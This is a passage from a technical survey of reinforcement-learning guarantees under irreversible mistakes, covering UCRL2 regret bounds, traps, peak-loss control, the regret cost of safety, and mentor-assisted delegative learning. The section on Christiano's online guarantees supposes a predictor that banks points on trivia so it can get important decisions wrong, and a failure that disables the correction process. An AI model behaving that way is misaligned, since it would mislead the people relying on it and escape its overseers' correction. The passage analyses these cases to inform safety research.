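(Regret here compares the learner's total reward with $T$ times the best long-run average reward. The best expected total over $T$ steps differs from this by at most the order of $D$.)

A rough calculation gives these factors. When the learner takes an action in a state for the $n$-th time, its estimate of the transition probabilities may be off by about $\sqrt{S/n}$. The harm from such an error is at most proportional to $D$, as explained below. There are $SA$ state-action pairs, and if the learner divides its $T$ steps among them, these errors add up to something on the order of $\sqrt{S}\sqrt{SAT}$. Multiplying by $D$ gives $DS\sqrt{AT}$, apart from the logarithm.

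In any fixed MDP, the regret from learning is even closer to a one-time loss. Jaksch and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at most about $34^2D^2S^2A\ln T/g$, plus a constant that depends on the MDP, where $g$ is the gap between the average rewards of the best and second-best policies. Going from a million steps to a trillion only doubles the logarithmic term. They also give a version that restarts its learning on a schedule and keeps regret sublinear, of order $T^{2/3}$, if the MDP changes a fixed number of times during the run.

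### The diameter as a second multiplier

In a bandit, a wrong action reduces the reward by at most $W$, the width of the reward range. In an MDP, the learner may then need about $D$ steps to get back to a good state, and it may lose up to $W$ on each step. A single mistake can therefore reduce the total reward by about $DW$.

Landing in a worse state loses the learner at most $DW$ units of reward if it then acts optimally, where $D$ is the diameter and $W$ is the width of the reward range. Suppose that starting in state $s'$ were worth over $DW$ units less than starting in state $s''$. A policy could travel from $s'$ to $s''$ in at most $D$ steps on average, giving up at most $W$ on each step, and then continue as if it had started in $s''$. It would lose at most $DW$ in total, which contradicts the assumption. The regret bound for UCRL2 is accordingly proportional to both $D$ and $W$. If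 each is 1,000, together they multiply the rest of the bound by one million.

Jaksch and colleagues also show that some dependence on $D$ is unavoidable. For any learner, there is an MDP in which its expected regret is at least

$$0.015\sqrt{D\,S\,A\,T},$$

provided that $S$ and $A$ are at least 10, $D\ge 20\log_A S$ and $T\ge DSA$. Their proof uses pairs of states, one with a reward of 0 and one with a reward of 1. On each step, the learner moves from one to the other with probability $4/D$ almost regardless of what it does. In just one of the pairs, one action slightly raises the chance of escaping from the state without reward, and the learner has to find it. A larger $D$ makes each extra escape more valuable, because the learner then stays longer in the good state. But it also makes the baseline probability smaller, and a given increase in a small probability is easier to detect. The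 two effects partly cancel, which is why $D$ appears under the square root.

The table compares two diameters for 10 states, 100 actions, rewards in $[0,1]$, a trillion ($10^{12}$) steps and $\delta=0.01$.

| Diameter | UCRL2's bound after $10^{12}$ steps | Lower bound for any learner | Steps until UCRL2's bound falls below the total possible reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 193 billion | 1.5 million | 33 billion |
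| 1,000 | 19 trillion | 15 million | 440 trillion |

For $D=10$, UCRL2's average loss is at most 19% of the maximum reward. For $D=1{,}000$, the bound is 19 times the total reward possible in the run, so it is uninformative. It takes about 13,000 times longer to become informative than for $D=10$, because the time needed grows as $D^2$ times a logarithmic factor. A one-time loss of this size may be far too large relative to how long the learner will operate.

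Part of the problem is that the analysis is loose. *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2020) proves a regret bound of order $\sqrt{D\,\Gamma SAT}$ for a variant of UCRL2, where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Theorists have also found an upper bound that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors.

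The diameter can also exaggerate the loss from a mistake, since it counts steps and ignores the rewards along the way. *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process* (2019) replaces $D$ in the bound for UCRL2 with the reward the learner loses on the way back, compared with receiving the maximum reward at every step. If the maximum is 1 and the way back takes 1,000 steps with a reward of 0.99 on each, the learner loses only 10 units. This improves the bound when the way back is long but well rewarded, but doesn't help when the learner spends a long time in a state with no reward.

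### From a long detour to a trap

If the learner can leave a bad state with probability $q$ on each step, it needs $1/q$ steps on average to get out, so $D$ is at least $1/q$ and grows without limit as $q$ falls. In the example above, UCRL2's bound exceeds the total possible reward once $D$ reaches 52. A better algorithm can raise this threshold but not remove it. When $D$ reaches $T/(SA)$, the lower bound becomes $0.015\,T$, so if the diameter grows in proportion to the horizon, the average loss per step need not shrink. At $q=0$ the state is a trap, the diameter is infinite, and the bound guarantees nothing.

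Whether a mistake can be undone therefore depends partly on the horizon. If $q$ is one in a million, a learner with 10,000 steps left has about a 1% chance of escaping, so it is effectively trapped even though the diameter is finite. With a billion steps left, escaping takes about 0.1% of the remaining time on average.

An infinite diameter can also result from a careless description of the environment rather than from danger. In the video game Breakout, a wall with a hole in the middle is a valid picture, but a player who starts with a solid wall can never produce it. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018), in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes*, explain that an optimistic learner keeps looking for unreachable states because it assumes that any state it has never visited gives the maximum reward and that it has some small chance of getting there.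 In their simulation of a taxi problem, 100 of the 500 states were unreachable, and the regret of the original method grew in proportion to the number of steps.

Their own algorithm, TUCRL, avoids this. If it has taken an action often enough without reaching an unvisited state, it treats a transition from that action to an unvisited state as impossible, though it reconsiders from time to time. Its regret bound depends only on the diameter of the part of the environment the learner can reach. But the theorem assumes that the learner can return to its starting state from anywhere it can go, so it applies when some states are unreachable but not when there are traps.

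### Judging the learner from where it stands

One can keep a guarantee in environments with traps by no longer counting the damage that an earlier mistake does to later rewards. Asymptotic optimality does this by judging the learner only from wherever it has ended up. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP*, discusses a similar measure for a fixed horizon. He notes that one early mistake may make it impossible to return to the states that the best policy would have visited, which is why regret bounds rely on some assumption about reachability. The *average loss* needs no such assumption. Without discounting, it is

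$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[V^{*}(s_t)-V^{\pi}(s_t)\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state that the learner has actually reached at step $t$, $V^{*}(s_t)$ is the best expected total reward from there over the remaining steps, and $V^{\pi}(s_t)$ is the learner's own.

Averaging in this way makes an irreversible mistake count for less. A learner that goes to Hell on the first of 10,000 steps has a loss of 10,000 on that step and none afterwards, because no policy could do better in Hell. Its average loss is 1. Suppose another learner, in a bandit, pulls a worthless lever 10,000 times while the other lever always gives a reward of 1. It could do better at every step by switching levers, so its average loss is about 5,000. Both learners get no reward, and each has a regret of 10,000.

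Plaut and colleagues object to standards of this kind because an agent that enters Hell counts as successful. Jaksch and colleagues also give an example without a trap. If regret counts only immediate rewards in the states a policy reaches, a policy that always takes the largest immediate reward has zero regret, even if it never moves to a state where the rewards are higher.

Defenders can reply that no learner can do better in all environments, as Heaven or Hell shows, and that a standard every learner fails is of little use. Judging a learner from its present state at least shows whether it makes the best of its situation. By Leike's theorem, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret where recovery is possible.

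This reply is strong for plain Heaven or Hell, but it doesn't help when the learner can get a clue. Suppose again that reading a sign for 100 steps reveals which action leads to Heaven, and that the learner can stop reading and choose at any time. A learner that reads the whole sign has a regret of 100 units. Its losses from the states it passes through are 100, 99, 98 and so on down to 1, which gives an average loss of about 0.505. A learner that ignores the sign and flips a coin has an expected regret of 5,000 units but an average loss of only 0.5. Average loss therefore ranks the coin flip slightly above reading the sign, even though the learner can do much better here than flip a coin.

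### Christiano's online guarantees

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses a related kind of guarantee to reason about future AI systems in *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. He asks what it should mean to assume that a system predicts well. One option is a *batch* guarantee, under which the system, after enough training examples, does nearly as well on average as the best predictor in some class on new examples from the same distribution. Christiano considers this almost impossible to use rigorously, because real-world data will normally differ from the training data. Under an *online* guarantee, the total quality of the system's predictions is close to that of the best fixed predictor in the class for any sequence of cases, even if later cases differ from earlier ones.

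Christiano considers this a good compromise between what is attainable and what is useful. The amount of regret depends on the feedback. In prediction, the system can learn afterwards how every predictor in the class would have done, and regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of predictors. If the system has to try each alternative to evaluate it, as may happen in reinforcement learning, regret is typically proportional to the number of alternatives. For a class of 1,000, regret is about 7 in the first case and 1,000 in the second, up to constants.

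But the guarantee covers only the total score. Christiano imagines a system that predicts at least as well as any human overall and is far better than humans at predicting some trivial detail. Each time it gets the detail right, it gains a point, which can offset a completely wrong prediction when people rely on it for an important decision. If it gains 100 points on trivia and there are 50 important decisions, it can get all 50 wrong and still beat every human on the total. Christiano calls this behaviour very unnatural, but the guarantee does not exclude it. The guarantee could instead require the system to do as well as a human who can consult it and could ignore it on the important decisions. Christiano finds this fix unsatisfying.

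Christiano has also argued that the harder problem arises when even a few errors are unacceptable. If a system fails on a small and shrinking share of cases during training, its developers can correct the failures and carry on, unless one of the failures disables the correction process. Christiano hopes for a model that never fails in that way, even in the laboratory, but a sublinear bound on total errors doesn't guarantee this.

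### Training where mistakes are harmless

Many real settings contain mistakes that can't be undone. Plaut and colleagues point out that a self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving superbly afterwards, and that nobody wants a surgical robot to try every possible behaviour. These settings have no finite diameter, so UCRL2's bound doesn't apply to them.

The natural reply is that the learner can make its mistakes in advance, in a simulation or a laboratory where every run can be restarted. Kawaguchi tested several learners on a simulated HIV patient, with four possible treatment choices each day. A learner has to find out how the drugs affect the virus and what happens to the immune system without them. The experiment ran for 30 episodes of 1,000 days each, or about 82 years of treatment. No real patient could be available for that long, and the learners' mistakes harmed no one because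 the patient was simulated.

However, the simulated patient is a set of six differential equations, and a regret bound proved for them applies to real patients only to the extent that the equations describe those patients correctly. Even in the simulation, an algorithm with a formal guarantee of near-optimal behaviour performed reasonably well only when Kawaguchi set its permitted error above the best total reward that any learner achieved, so the guarantee ruled out very little.

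Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will inevitably meet real-world situations that its training did not cover, and that models often behave unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. Christiano sees this difficulty in batch guarantees. If the learner stops exploring after training, it may never discover where the simulation was wrong. If it keeps exploring, it will try actions whose real effects the simulation left uncertain, and some of those may be irreversible.

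## The view that the worst loss should be bounded directly

A limit on the total loss may be the wrong thing to prove if some mistakes are irreversible and the learner can't make all of them in a simulation, because it treats one very large loss like many small ones that add up to the same amount. Suppose one patient's blood pressure is 1 unit too high for 1,000 minutes and another's is 100 units too high for 10 minutes. The total excess is the same, but the short spike is far more dangerous.

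On this view, a guarantee should limit the worst loss itself. The usual reply, that the rewards should have counted the spike more heavily, requires someone to put a number on the disaster, and the regret bound then grows in proportion to that number. A direct limit needs only a threshold, such as the load at which a bridge fails. (Another option is to multiply the payoffs of the steps instead of adding them, so that one disaster ruins the whole result.)

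*Safety by Design* (2026) applies a mild version of this idea to bandits. It requires the actual cost of an action to stay below a threshold with high probability, whereas a limit on the expected cost allows rare disasters. For example, an action that costs 1,000 with 1% probability and nothing otherwise has an expected cost of 10. It satisfies a limit of 20 on the expected cost, but violates a requirement that the actual cost stay below 20 with 99.9% probability. Even under this requirement, a run of 10,000 steps could still average ten violations, since each step can have a 0.1% chance of one.

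### The smallest peak a controller can guarantee

A stricter guarantee would limit the loss on every step of every run. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, works out the best possible guarantee of this kind for a very simple system. Let $x_t$ be the deviation of some quantity, such as a temperature, from its target at step $t$. It starts at 0 and changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + u_t + w_t .$$

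Here $u_t$ is the controller's correction and $w_t$ is a disturbance between −1 and 1. The fixed number $a$ determines how a deviation changes on its own. If $a=2$, it doubles at every step, and if $a=-2$, it doubles and changes sign. The controller knows only that $a$ lies between $-\Delta$ and $\Delta$. (In this section, $\Delta$ measures uncertainty about $a$, not a gap between two levers.) The controller tries to keep the *peak*, the largest size that $x_t$ reaches, as small as possible for the worst $a$ and the worst disturbances.

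A controller that knew $a$ could set $u_t=-a\,x_t$, which cancels the old deviation and leaves only the latest disturbance. The peak would then be 1. Ho proves that without this knowledge, the smallest peak that any controller can guarantee is exactly

$$1+\Delta .$$

The proof that no controller can do better takes two steps. With $\Delta=3$, it goes as follows:

1. The first disturbance moves the deviation from 0 to 1, or further if the controller was already pushing that way. Since $x_0=0$, the value of $a$ had no effect on this step, so the controller has learned nothing about it.
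2. The controller chooses its next correction. Whatever it chooses, either $a=3$ or $a=-3$ gives a deviation of at least 3, because the correction can't oppose both. A disturbance in the same direction adds 1, so the peak is at least 4.

The best controller tracks the interval of values of $a$ consistent with its observations. At each step it acts as if $a$ were the midpoint $m_t$ of that interval and sets $u_t=-m_t x_t$. Each observation places $a$ in a range of width $2/|x_t|$, so a larger deviation gives a narrower range. In the worst case above, the midpoint is 0, so the controller makes no correction and the deviation jumps to 4. Only $a=3$ can explain such a large jump. The controller then uses this exact value and keeps the deviation within 1 from then on.

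The controller learns less about $a$ from a smaller deviation, but its remaining error is also multiplied by a smaller number. If the deviation reaches 3 instead of 4, the controller knows that $a$ is between 2 and 3 and acts as if it were 2.5. Its error is at most 0.5, so the next deviation is at most $0.5\times3+1=2.5$. Ho proves that the width of the remaining interval times the size of the deviation never exceeds $2\Delta$, and the next deviation is at most half that product plus 1.

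### Why exploring raises the peak

This controller never makes a correction just to learn something. Ho shows that the usual exploration methods raise the worst-case peak, because a test push moves the system before the controller can use what it learns from the push. A push of size 1 at the start can combine with the first disturbance to give a deviation of 2. If $a$ is 3, the deviation then grows to 6, and the next disturbance raises it to 7.

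| Method, for $\Delta=3$ | Worst-case peak |
|---|---|
| Knows $a$ from the start | 1 |
| Acts on the midpoint | 4 |
| Adds one test push of size 1 at the start | 7 |
| Experiments first, then fixes its estimate for good | at least 7 |
| Always acts on an extreme value of the interval | at least 11 |

If no test push from rest exceeds 1, the disturbances can cancel every push, so the controller learns nothing before it fixes its estimate and the peak in the fourth row is infinite. Optimism, the principle behind UCRL2, doesn't help either. A controller that knew $a$ could hold the peak to 1 from rest whatever $a$ was, so no value of $a$ is more promising than another. An optimistic controller that breaks the tie in favour of an extreme value gets the result in the last row.

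These results depend on minimizing the peak. Ho notes that if the controller instead minimizes accumulated squared deviations, the best policy can include deliberate exploration. The results also assume worst-case disturbances and a fixed $a$. If $a$ could change at every step and $\Delta$ were at least 1, no controller could guarantee any finite peak. For systems with $n$ interacting variables, Ho conjectures, but does not prove, that the best guaranteed peak grows like $\Delta^n$. With $\Delta=3$ and five variables, that is on the order of 243.

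Even in the simple system, the best guarantee may be too weak. If the equipment breaks at a deviation of 3 and $\Delta$ is 3, no controller is guaranteed to protect it. Someone would have to reduce $\Delta$ to below 2 before switching the controller on.

### Low regret without a low peak, and the reverse

Ho also uses this system to compare regret with the peak, and finds that neither one controls the other.

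For one direction, define a *mistake* as any step where the deviation exceeds 1 by more than some small margin. A controller that knew $a$ would make no mistakes, so regret is the number of mistakes. Suppose the midpoint controller adds a test push at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, each larger than the last and growing without limit. After the first few, each push causes at most three mistakes, because the huge deviation reveals $a$ so precisely that the controller recovers almost at once. In 10,001 steps there are 13 pushes, so regret is at most 39 plus a constant that doesn't depend on the horizon. Regret therefore grows only like $\log T$, while the peak deviation has no limit.

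For the other direction, let the cost of a step be the size of the deviation, $|x_t|$. Suppose that $\Delta=3$, that $a$ is really 1, and that the only disturbance is a push of 0.25 at the start. With $a=1$, a deviation stays where it is unless the controller corrects it. The observation that $x$ stayed at 0.25 is consistent with every $a$ between −3 and 5, so the midpoint controller learns nothing. It keeps acting on $a=0$ and makes no correction, and the deviation remains at 0.25 forever. A controller that knew $a$ would remove it after one step. The midpoint controller's regret is therefore

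$$\frac{T-1}{\Delta+1},$$

or 2,500 for $T=10{,}001$. It has the best possible peak guarantee, yet its regret is linear.

A defender of regret can object that the first example is unfair because it only counts mistakes. A deviation of 1.5 gets the same weight as one of a million, so the count doesn't limit the size. On this view, the problem is the cost function, and regret measured with a better one might be fine.

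Ho answers that both directions also hold with the single cost $|x_t|$. If the test pushes come at doubling intervals and grow in proportion to the square root of the time, regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$ for every $a$ and every sequence of disturbances, but the peak still has no limit. In Ho's simulations with $\Delta=5$ and about two million steps, regret stayed below about 50,000. The last push exceeded 10,000, while the midpoint controller's peak was 6. The midpoint controller ranks higher when the cost counts mistakes, but the controller with the unlimited peak ranks higher when the cost adds up deviations.

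This answers most of the objection. With a cost of $|x_t|$, low regret constrains the largest deviation over a fixed horizon, but only loosely, and less so as the horizon grows. A cost that rises more steeply would constrain it more. However, the standard bounds assume a fixed reward range, so they don't cover costs with no upper limit, and a cost with an upper limit is the same for all deviations beyond some size.

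The linear regret in the other example is less conclusive because it applies to one particular controller. Ho notes that other controllers achieve the same best peak, and the proof doesn't rule out that one of them has lower regret. Showing that safety itself increases regret would require a lower bound on the regret of every safe policy.

### What safety costs in regret

*When Can Safe Controllers Adapt?* (Saligrama, 2026) provides such a bound. The learner must keep the probability of any safety violation during the run below a small tolerance under every model it considers plausible at the start. Regret compares the learner with a policy that knows the true model and only has to be safe under that one.

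A learner considering two models *commits* to one when it takes the first action that leaves no safe way to continue if the other is true. A safe learner may commit only if it would very rarely do so when the other model is true, so it needs strong evidence before it takes that action. *Precommitment information* is the most evidence that a safe policy can gather before it commits. Formally, it is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, over all safe policies, between the distributions of what the learner would observe under the two models, with the record stopped just before the observation that the committing action produces.

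Heaven or Hell is the extreme case. The first action commits the learner, and without a sign the precommitment information is zero. Saligrama's main example is more gradual. A machine runs for $T$ steps, and on each step the learner sets its power $u_t$ between 0 and 1 and receives a reward of $u_t$. The machine can absorb a limited amount of heat, its *headroom* $d_t$, and running it uses this up:

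$$d_{t+1} = d_t - \theta u_t^2 .$$

A healthy machine has $\theta=0$ and never overheats. A worn one has $\theta=1$ and overheats once the headroom falls below 0. The learner sees the headroom only through a noisy reading $y_t=\theta u_t+\xi_t$, where the noise $\xi_t$ is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma=1$.

Let the initial headroom be $d_0=8$. To be safe on a worn machine, the squares of the power settings must add up to at most 8. Over 1,000 steps, the best safe plan is to run at a power of about 0.09 throughout, which earns a total reward of about 89. Someone who knew that the machine was healthy would run it at full power and earn 1,000.

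The learner would like to find out which machine it has. Each reading provides $\theta^2u_t^2/(2\sigma^2)$ *nats* of evidence on average, where $n$ nats correspond to odds of $e^n$ to 1. But the squares can add up to at most $d_0/\theta$ before the learner commits, so the total is at most

$$\frac{\theta d_0}{2\sigma^2} = 4 \text{ nats}.$$

Running the machine at higher power gives more evidence per step but uses up the allowance sooner. Waiting doesn't help, because the machine gives no evidence at zero power.

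Saligrama sets the tolerance for violations at $1/T^2$, which is one in a million here. To commit reliably on a healthy machine while committing so rarely on a worn one, a learner needs about $2\ln T$ nats of information, or 13.8 for 1,000 steps, but it can get only 4. By the theorem, a safe learner can therefore commit in at most about 34% of runs on a healthy machine. In the other runs it earns at most 89 units, so its expected regret is at least about 600.

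A longer run makes the problem worse. The available evidence stays at 4 nats while the required evidence keeps growing, and over a million steps a safe policy can commit to full power in at most about 16% of runs. Every uniformly safe policy therefore has linear regret on the healthy machine. If the wear could be any amount from zero up, the worst-case regret is at least about half of the reward that full power would earn, because a very slightly worn machine is almost indistinguishable from a healthy one but would also eventually overheat at full power.

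Part of this regret comes from the strict tolerance. If a 1% chance of overheating were acceptable no matter how long the run, the same theorem would guarantee a regret of only about 58 units over 1,000 steps, though regret would still be linear. Saligrama also notes that the theorem does not cover rules that allow a limited *number* of violations. In some bandit problems, such a rule permits the very experiments that a safety guarantee rules out, and near-optimal learning becomes possible again.

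A learner that assumed the machine was healthy would have no regret on a healthy machine, but it would overheat a worn one on the ninth step. Those who want to bound the worst loss directly can accept linear regret to avoid overheating. For them, the theorem shows how large that regret is and when the learner has to incur it.

### Learning without using up the safety margin

The obstacle in this example is that every informative action permanently uses up headroom. Saligrama shows that small changes to the system can remove this obstacle. If the machine sheds 0.1 units of heat per step, the learner can keep testing it indefinitely and collects the required 13.8 nats after about 200 steps. A sensor that measures headroom directly would also work. After a test that would use one unit of headroom on a worn machine, the two machines differ permanently by one unit, and each later reading adds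 half a nat even at zero power.

Partial evidence can also be useful. In another of Saligrama's examples, one of eight components is faulty, and the learner has 36 steps to inspect them before it must act. It then has to divide its protective effort among all the components it still suspects, and its reward per step is 1 divided by their number. Over the whole run of 1,000 steps, a learner that keeps protecting all eight averages about 0.16 per step, and one that knew the faulty component would average 1. A learner that drops a component only on very strong evidence averages 0.39. It usually fails to identify the fault, but on average it narrows the list to between three and four components.

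Full recovery is possible when an experiment is safe, informative and repeatable. Saligrama's example is a car that repeatedly drives towards a wall and brakes as hard as it can. The learner chooses the car's starting speed for each approach, and this speed is also the reward. The highest safe speed from distance $D$ is $\sqrt{2D\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the unknown braking strength.

Every approach gives the learner a noisy measurement of $\theta$ without using anything up, since the car returns to the same starting point. The learner computes a range that very probably contains $\theta$, and chooses the speed that is safe for the lowest value in the range. As the range narrows, the speed rises towards the best safe speed. The probability of ever hitting the wall in $T$ approaches is at most $1/T^2$, and regret is of order

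$$\sqrt{T\log T},$$

which is close to the $\sqrt{T}$ rate for ordinary bandits.

The learner must use its estimate cautiously. If it used its average measurement directly, it would overestimate $\theta$ half the time, and every overestimate means a crash. More data make the overestimates smaller but no less frequent. Such a learner has an 82% chance of crashing at least once by the eleventh approach. In Saligrama's simulation, with true braking strength 1 and possible values from 0.5 to 1.5, the cautious learner never crashed in 20,000 runs of 5,000 approaches. A learner that always assumed the weakest brakes would also be safe, but it would drive at speed 1 instead of 1.41 and have a regret of about 2,070.

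The theorem for this case covers a single unknown quantity for which assuming a lower value is always safer. It is not a converse of the lower bound, because even when safe policies can gather plenty of evidence, there may be no safe way to move from testing to the better behaviour, or different pairs of models may require different tests that no single safe policy can combine.

### What a planner loses by predicting averages

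In all these examples, the learner can work out which outcomes are possible under each model. Many planning systems don't keep that information. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) studies planners based on *latent world models*, neural networks that represent each situation as a list of numbers and predict how an action will change it. Training with squared error makes such a network predict the average of the possible outcomes.

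Consider an agent with a direct route across ice and a detour around it. The crossing takes 10 steps and the detour 20. An episode lasts 50 steps, so an agent that falls through the ice and never reaches the goal counts as taking 50. Chowdhury and colleagues compare two environments:

- In one, the ice always holds. The first step of the crossing leads to a situation whose numerical description is midway between "on the ice" and "fallen through".
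- In the other, that step leads to each of those two outcomes with probability 1/2. The crossing then takes $0.5\times10+0.5\times50=30$ steps on average.

The average prediction is identical in both environments, so a planner with no other information about them must cross with the same probability $q$ in each. On average, it loses $10(1-q)$ steps where the ice is safe, by taking the detour too often, and $10q$ steps where the ice is unsafe, so the two losses always add up to 10. In general, if the crossing takes $T$ steps, the episode lasts $L$ steps and the agent falls through with probability $p$, the sum of the losses is at least $p(L-T)/2$, rounded down.

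The argument resembles Heaven or Hell, but here better predictions solve the problem. A planner that knows the probability of each outcome, and how long it takes to reach the goal from there, chooses correctly in both environments. More computing time doesn't make up for missing this information. Chowdhury and colleagues let a planner that predicts a single future consider 20 to 22 times as many candidate plans, and it still did worse than their own planner on all four tasks compared.

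Their planner samples eight possible futures for each plan and averages the time to the goal. On a simulated version of the ice problem, it succeeded in 99.5% of episodes, compared with 73.0% when it sampled only one. Across nine tasks, its success rate averaged 66.8%, against 45.4% for the published planner it builds on. It did poorly on tasks involving moving objects, where the underlying model often failed even without the added danger.

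This planner still minimizes an average rather than limiting the worst outcome. That works because a fall loses at most the remaining steps of the episode, so the loss is known and limited. Chowdhury and colleagues also tried a more cautious rule that scores each plan by its worst sampled futures. When the plan could not be changed along the way, this rule averaged 58.1% across the nine tasks, slightly below the 60.0% for ordinary averaging over sampled futures. Predicting the possible outcomes separately helped on these tasks, but giving extra weight to the worst ones did not.

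## The view that the learner needs help from someone who knows

Planning for the ice to break only helps an agent that knows ice can break. The safe learners in the previous section all started with knowledge of this kind, such as how fast a deviation could grow or how weak a car's brakes might be. A learner without it can find out that an action is ruinous only by taking it, and by then it is too late. On this view, the knowledge has to come from outside the learner.

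Kosoy argues that this is a modest requirement. If a person can already do a task, the knowledge exists, and the difficulty is getting it into the algorithm. Much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally, so it may be easier to let the learner ask a person while it works. That person is the *mentor*, or "advisor" in Kosoy's paper. If the learner can hand some decisions to the mentor, regret can remain the measure of success even in environments with traps. The number of such decisions also has to stay small, since a learner that always asks saves the mentor no work.

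### Delegating when an action might be unsafe

Kosoy calls this setting *delegative reinforcement learning*. On each step, the agent either acts or delegates. If it delegates, the mentor picks the action, and the agent sees that action and the state that follows. The agent starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses. Each describes an environment, which is a finite-state MDP, and how the mentor behaves in it.

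The mentor has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an unsafe action, meaning one that loses value in the long run.
- It takes the best long-run action with a probability above some $\epsilon$, which can be small.

The agent follows a cautious version of PSRL:

1. At the start of each interval of $\ell$ steps, it draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and adopts the best policy for that hypothesis.
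2. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still on the list gives the mentor some chance of taking that action in the current state. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never takes unsafe ones, and the agent takes it. Otherwise it delegates.
3. It updates its beliefs using the new state and, if it delegated, the mentor's choice.
4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If this removes the hypothesis it was following, it takes any action it knows to be safe until the interval ends, and delegates if there is none.

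In Heaven or Hell, PSRL alone would go to Hell half the time if A and B were equally likely. Kosoy's agent might also draw A and plan to take action 1. But the mentor would never take that action in B, so the agent delegates. The mentor takes the right action, the agent learns from it which environment it is in, and the regret is zero.

The agent doesn't have to delegate often, because each delegation is informative. It delegates only when its current hypothesis assigns a probability above $\epsilon$ to the mentor taking some action, while another hypothesis assigns that action zero probability. If the mentor takes the action, the agent can rule out the other hypothesis. If the mentor keeps choosing other actions, the current hypothesis becomes less credible. If the current hypothesis is true and $\epsilon=0.1$, the mentor would take the action at least once in 44 delegations from the same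 state with a probability of about 99%.

Step 4 lets the agent take calculated risks. Without it, a far-fetched hypothesis could keep the agent delegating long after the evidence counted against it. But the agent could also discard the true hypothesis and then enter a trap.

Let $K$ be the number of actions and $\bar t$ roughly the number of units of reward that a recoverable mistake can cost. Kosoy proves that the average regret over the $N$ hypotheses is at most

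$$C\left(\eta N+\frac{\bar t}{\ell}+\sqrt{\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell\ln N}{\eta}}+\frac{(1-\gamma)\,\ell\ln N}{\eta^{2}}\Big(\frac1\epsilon+K\Big)\right)$$

for some constant $C$. The term $\eta N$ covers the risk of discarding the truth. A lower threshold reduces this risk but makes the last two terms larger, because the agent has to delegate more. If $\ell$ grows like the fourth root of the horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $\eta$ shrinks at the same rate, all four terms shrink together. Total regret is then of order $T^{3/4}$ over a horizon of $T$ steps, and the number of delegations is usually of order $T^{1/4}$. Ignoring all other factors, that is 1,000 units of regret and 10 delegations for 10,000 steps.

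The other factors are large, however. The version of the bound that holds for every hypothesis on the list grows with $N^{3/2}$. With 10 hypotheses, four actions, $\epsilon=0.1$ and recoverable mistakes that lose about 9 units, the bound on average regret falls to 0.1 only when the horizon reaches about 3 trillion steps, even if $C=1$.

### Doing better than the mentor

Kosoy measures the agent's regret against the best policy for the environment, not against the mentor. The mentor can be mediocre, because the two conditions require only that it avoid permanent damage and sometimes take the best action.

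Suppose there are ten levers, one of which always gives a reward of 1 while the others give nothing. A mentor who pulls levers at random meets both conditions for any $\epsilon$ below 0.1, because no pull does permanent harm and each lever has a 10% chance of being pulled. An agent that always delegated to this mentor would average 0.1 per step, but Kosoy's agent learns which lever gives the reward, and its average approaches 1 as the horizon grows. It learns from the mentor which actions are safe to try, then finds the best of them by experimenting.

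The condition on safety is much stricter. A mentor with even a tiny chance of taking an unsafe action in some state fails it. A mentor who responds too slowly to a danger under way also fails it, because every step of delay may lose value permanently.

Kosoy has relaxed the condition to cover catastrophes that the mentor can't prevent alone. While a catastrophe threatens, the mentor may now make choices that lose some long-term value. It must still have some chance of taking each step that the best plan requires, and it must avoid permanent damage once the danger is over.

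In Kosoy's example, averting the catastrophe requires a correct plan of $n$ binary choices, and each step spent on the problem carries a risk of about $n^{-5}$. The mentor can recognize this plan but searches for it at random. With $n=30$ there are about a billion possible plans, and the risk per step is one in 24 million, so the mentor will almost certainly fail to find the plan in time. The agent has a short list of candidate plans, and it can assemble one in 30 steps and have the mentor judge it. As $n$ grows, the mentor's chance of catastrophe tends to 1 and the agent's tends to 0. The bound for the agent falls slowly, though, like $n^{-1/4}$. Ignoring constants, this is 43% for $n=30$, and it reaches 10% only at $n=10{,}000$.

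Help can also be information about consequences. In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, Maillard and co-authors (2019) let the learner name a policy and request a *rollout*, a record of what happens when that policy runs. Like the exploration steps in Taylor's models, rollouts give the learner experience without the damage. In a large class of MDPs with traps, their algorithm has regret of order $\sqrt T$ and requests only about $\ln T$ steps of rollouts. For $T = 10{,}000$ steps, these are 100 and 9, ignoring constants. But the regret bound depends on how much harm an irreversible action can do, and Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that in the worst case both the regret and the number of rollouts become linear in $T$.

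### Multiplying the chances of survival

Kosoy's agent needs a finite list of hypotheses and must compute its beliefs about all of them. In a complex environment, such a list may not be available, and the learner may never see exactly the same situation twice. Plaut, Zhu and Russell instead rely on similarity between situations.

They also change what the learner tries to maximize. The payoff $\mu_t$ on step $t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is then the probability of getting through the whole run. The learner's regret is

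$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,\pi^m(x_t))\;-\;\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the situation, $y_t$ the learner's action and $\pi^m$ the mentor's policy. This is how much likelier the learner is than the mentor to cause a catastrophe. The learner never observes the payoffs, since in reality one sees only whether a catastrophe happened and not how probable it was. All its information comes from watching the mentor's answers.

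Ordinary sublinear regret would be useless here. If the learner's extra risk adds up to $\sqrt T$, it totals 100 over 10,000 steps, or an average of 1% per step, and the learner's chance of surviving all of them is about $e^{-100}$. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the *total* regret to go to zero as the horizon grows. To keep the total extra risk over 10,000 steps below 1%, the average per step must be below one in a million.

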